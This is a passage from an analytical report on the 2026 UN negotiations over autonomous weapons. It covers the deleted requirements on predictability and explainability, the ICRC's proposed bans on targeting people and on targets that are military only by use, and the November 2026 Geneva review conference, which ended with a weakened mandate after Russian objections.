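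| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not included | Added by July, removed before adoption |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Removed |

Italy said that the adopted measures gave concrete form to human judgment and control, while Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying them in practice. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the group cut some measures and those it kept are general. The Red Cross pointed out during the debate that the draft set no maximum area or time, and that some measures required only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon.

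In the example of the truck on the farm track, the outcome depends on whether "timely" means early enough to spare the cyclist. The December wording also let a state choose between deactivation by a person and deactivation by a mechanism inside the weapon. A munition with no radio could therefore comply by destroying itself after 30 minutes. That would limit how long it endangers people, but would not protect anyone who walks up to the truck before then.

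Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the Red Cross wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements. They had a good case for small munitions, even though each one explodes only once, because the agreed definition of an autonomous weapon covers several weapons "operating together". Under that definition, 20 munitions that share one search could form a single system with 20 possible strikes. A limit of three would make a commander check the area again before a fourth.

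### The loss of predictability and explainability

The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 2 September, according to a United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed the wording as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Other delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war and that states interpreted them differently. The chair reported this objection on 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026) and tried to save the paragraph by adding explanations. A day and a half later, the draft no longer included the terms.

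Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but doesn't match each deletion to a government. It also regrets that the group cut the references to design and development and narrowed the applicable law to IHL. The chair's description, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is somewhat wider than IHL, and Panama had argued during the debate that human rights law applies in armed conflict too. The United States, supported by Britain, had suggested similar wording for the applicable law, while Israel wanted to refer only to applicable IHL. The chair then used the wording of the convention's preamble, which every party had already accepted.

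The objection to the four terms is partly correct. The law of war has no rule that a weapon must be explainable, but its existing rules imply some predictability, because an officer who has to anticipate civilian harm needs to know how the munition will behave. The adopted text keeps part of this, since by the chair's account it still requires that people can understand how an autonomous weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

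Of the four, predictability probably matters most to the person launching a small munition, who has to know whether it will attack a bus. Explainability and traceability would matter more afterwards. If the munition struck a grain lorry, an investigator would want to know whether the software mistook the lorry for an army truck, someone set the wrong search area, or an update changed the target profile. An operator could not study such an explanation during a 15-minute flight, but without it the army might be unable to prevent similar mistakes.

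The chair also deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have. Armenia regretted that the text did not address transfers, including the risk that weapons could reach someone other than the buyer. France and the United States said that the review of modified weapons still needed work. This is a particular problem for loitering munitions, because their software may change often.

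### The Red Cross's two additions

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but proposed two rules that go beyond existing law.

One rule proposed by the ICRC would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with target profiles that represent people. The ICRC sees these weapons as a danger to civilians and to soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded. It also fears that police forces would use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. This last concern is especially relevant to munitions that are cheap and fit in a backpack.

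For small munitions, the ban would end missions in which the weapon searches a trench line for soldiers and attacks any it finds. An operator could still mark a particular soldier on the screen and order an attack, because the weapon would not be autonomous. Many makers advertise target profiles for people. They could keep these profiles in a munition that cannot strike without approval, but not in one that also has an autonomous mode, even an unused one, because the ban covers development as well as use.

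Crewed vehicles would mostly remain lawful targets under this rule. A munition that recognises the shape of a tank has a target profile for an object, even though the strike will probably kill the crew. Motorcycles are harder to classify. If the software detects a motorcycle and rider together, its profile seems to represent a person, but if it detects only the motorcycle, it may attack the same rider without breaking the ban. Unless negotiators settle such cases, makers would settle them by how they label their software.

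The other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, military radars, missiles and warships. It would rule out attacks on objects that are military objectives only because of their use, purpose or location, such as the baker's lorry while it carried soldiers.

This rule would probably constrain small munitions more than large ones. A Harpy hunting military radars would satisfy it. But infantry units want to hit pickup trucks, houses occupied by soldiers, and requisitioned lorries. Most of these are military objectives only while the army uses them, so a person would have to choose each one. An army truck of a purely military model should qualify, but a small munition's camera may not distinguish it from a similar civilian truck, in which case the rule would be unsafe in practice even though it is lawful in principle. Gas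 tanks like those the drone in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly learned to recognise would not qualify.

The restriction would forbid some lawful strikes, for example on a bridge that only enemy columns use, and governments that oppose it can object on those grounds. The ICRC intends the rule to go beyond present law. The drawback seems modest for loitering munitions with a working link, because an operator can mark the bridge, but it is greater for an army that expects to have no link.

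### Which arrangements the text touches

Of the five arrangements, the agreed text clearly covers only category and area missions. It does not cover steered or marked-target strikes. It covers designated groups only if the "group" is really a type of target, and category with consent only if the munition can strike without approval after losing its link.

The text therefore does not cover most of the small munitions that have killed people in Ukraine. It would not have applied to the hand-flown drones used to hunt cyclists in Kherson, attacks that existing law already prohibits. An army could also avoid the text's measures on control by adding an approval button to a munition. This seriously limits an agreement about human control, though it follows from the decision to negotiate about autonomous weapons rather than remote killing in general.

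### From the vote in New York to the November conference

The expert group recommended that the review conference endorse its text and decide on further work. In October, before the conference met, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The General Assembly's resolution of the previous year had called for weapons to be used only where they can comply with IHL, while recognising that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. The vote is good evidence of broad concern, but a state can support such a resolution without wanting a treaty, and fewer than half as many states had endorsed negotiations in September.

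The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names seven countries that had proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. The details deserve some caution because Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors.

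Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what the term meant.

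Supporters of a treaty made most of their concessions overnight. They first gave up a guaranteed protocol and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would be presumed to be a protocol. Then they gave up that presumption. At about 2:00 on Saturday the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow permitting any negotiations. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The talks ended just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

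Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in the headline and describes both as weakening the text over the week, but reports specific objections in the last hours only from Russia. The evidence that Russia blocked the word "negotiate" is therefore stronger than the evidence about what the United States would have accepted if Russia had given way.

States now have two years to draw up an instrument by consensus. The 2027 meetings will have to begin with questions the mandate leaves open, including whether the instrument will be binding and whether it will prohibit anything. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. There are some grounds for optimism. The old mandate called for experts to formulate *elements* of an instrument, while the new one calls for the instrument itself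 and does not rule out a binding one.

Critics stress that any single state can still prevent that. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed the slowness of diplomats in general. The critics have a strong case on the veto, because Russia's delegate had said in September that his country saw no need for new restrictions, and nothing in the new mandate gives Russia a reason to change its position.

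Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. In the General Assembly, no state could veto the start of negotiations, but a treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it. Russia, the United States, Israel and Turkey, which all make loitering munitions, have given little sign that they would join. India and South Korea also warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the main makers could still commit its members not to buy or use munitions that search for people, and it could set numbers for limits that the Geneva text leaves unquantified. But it would give a member state's soldiers no assurance about who controls the munitions overhead if their opponent had not joined.
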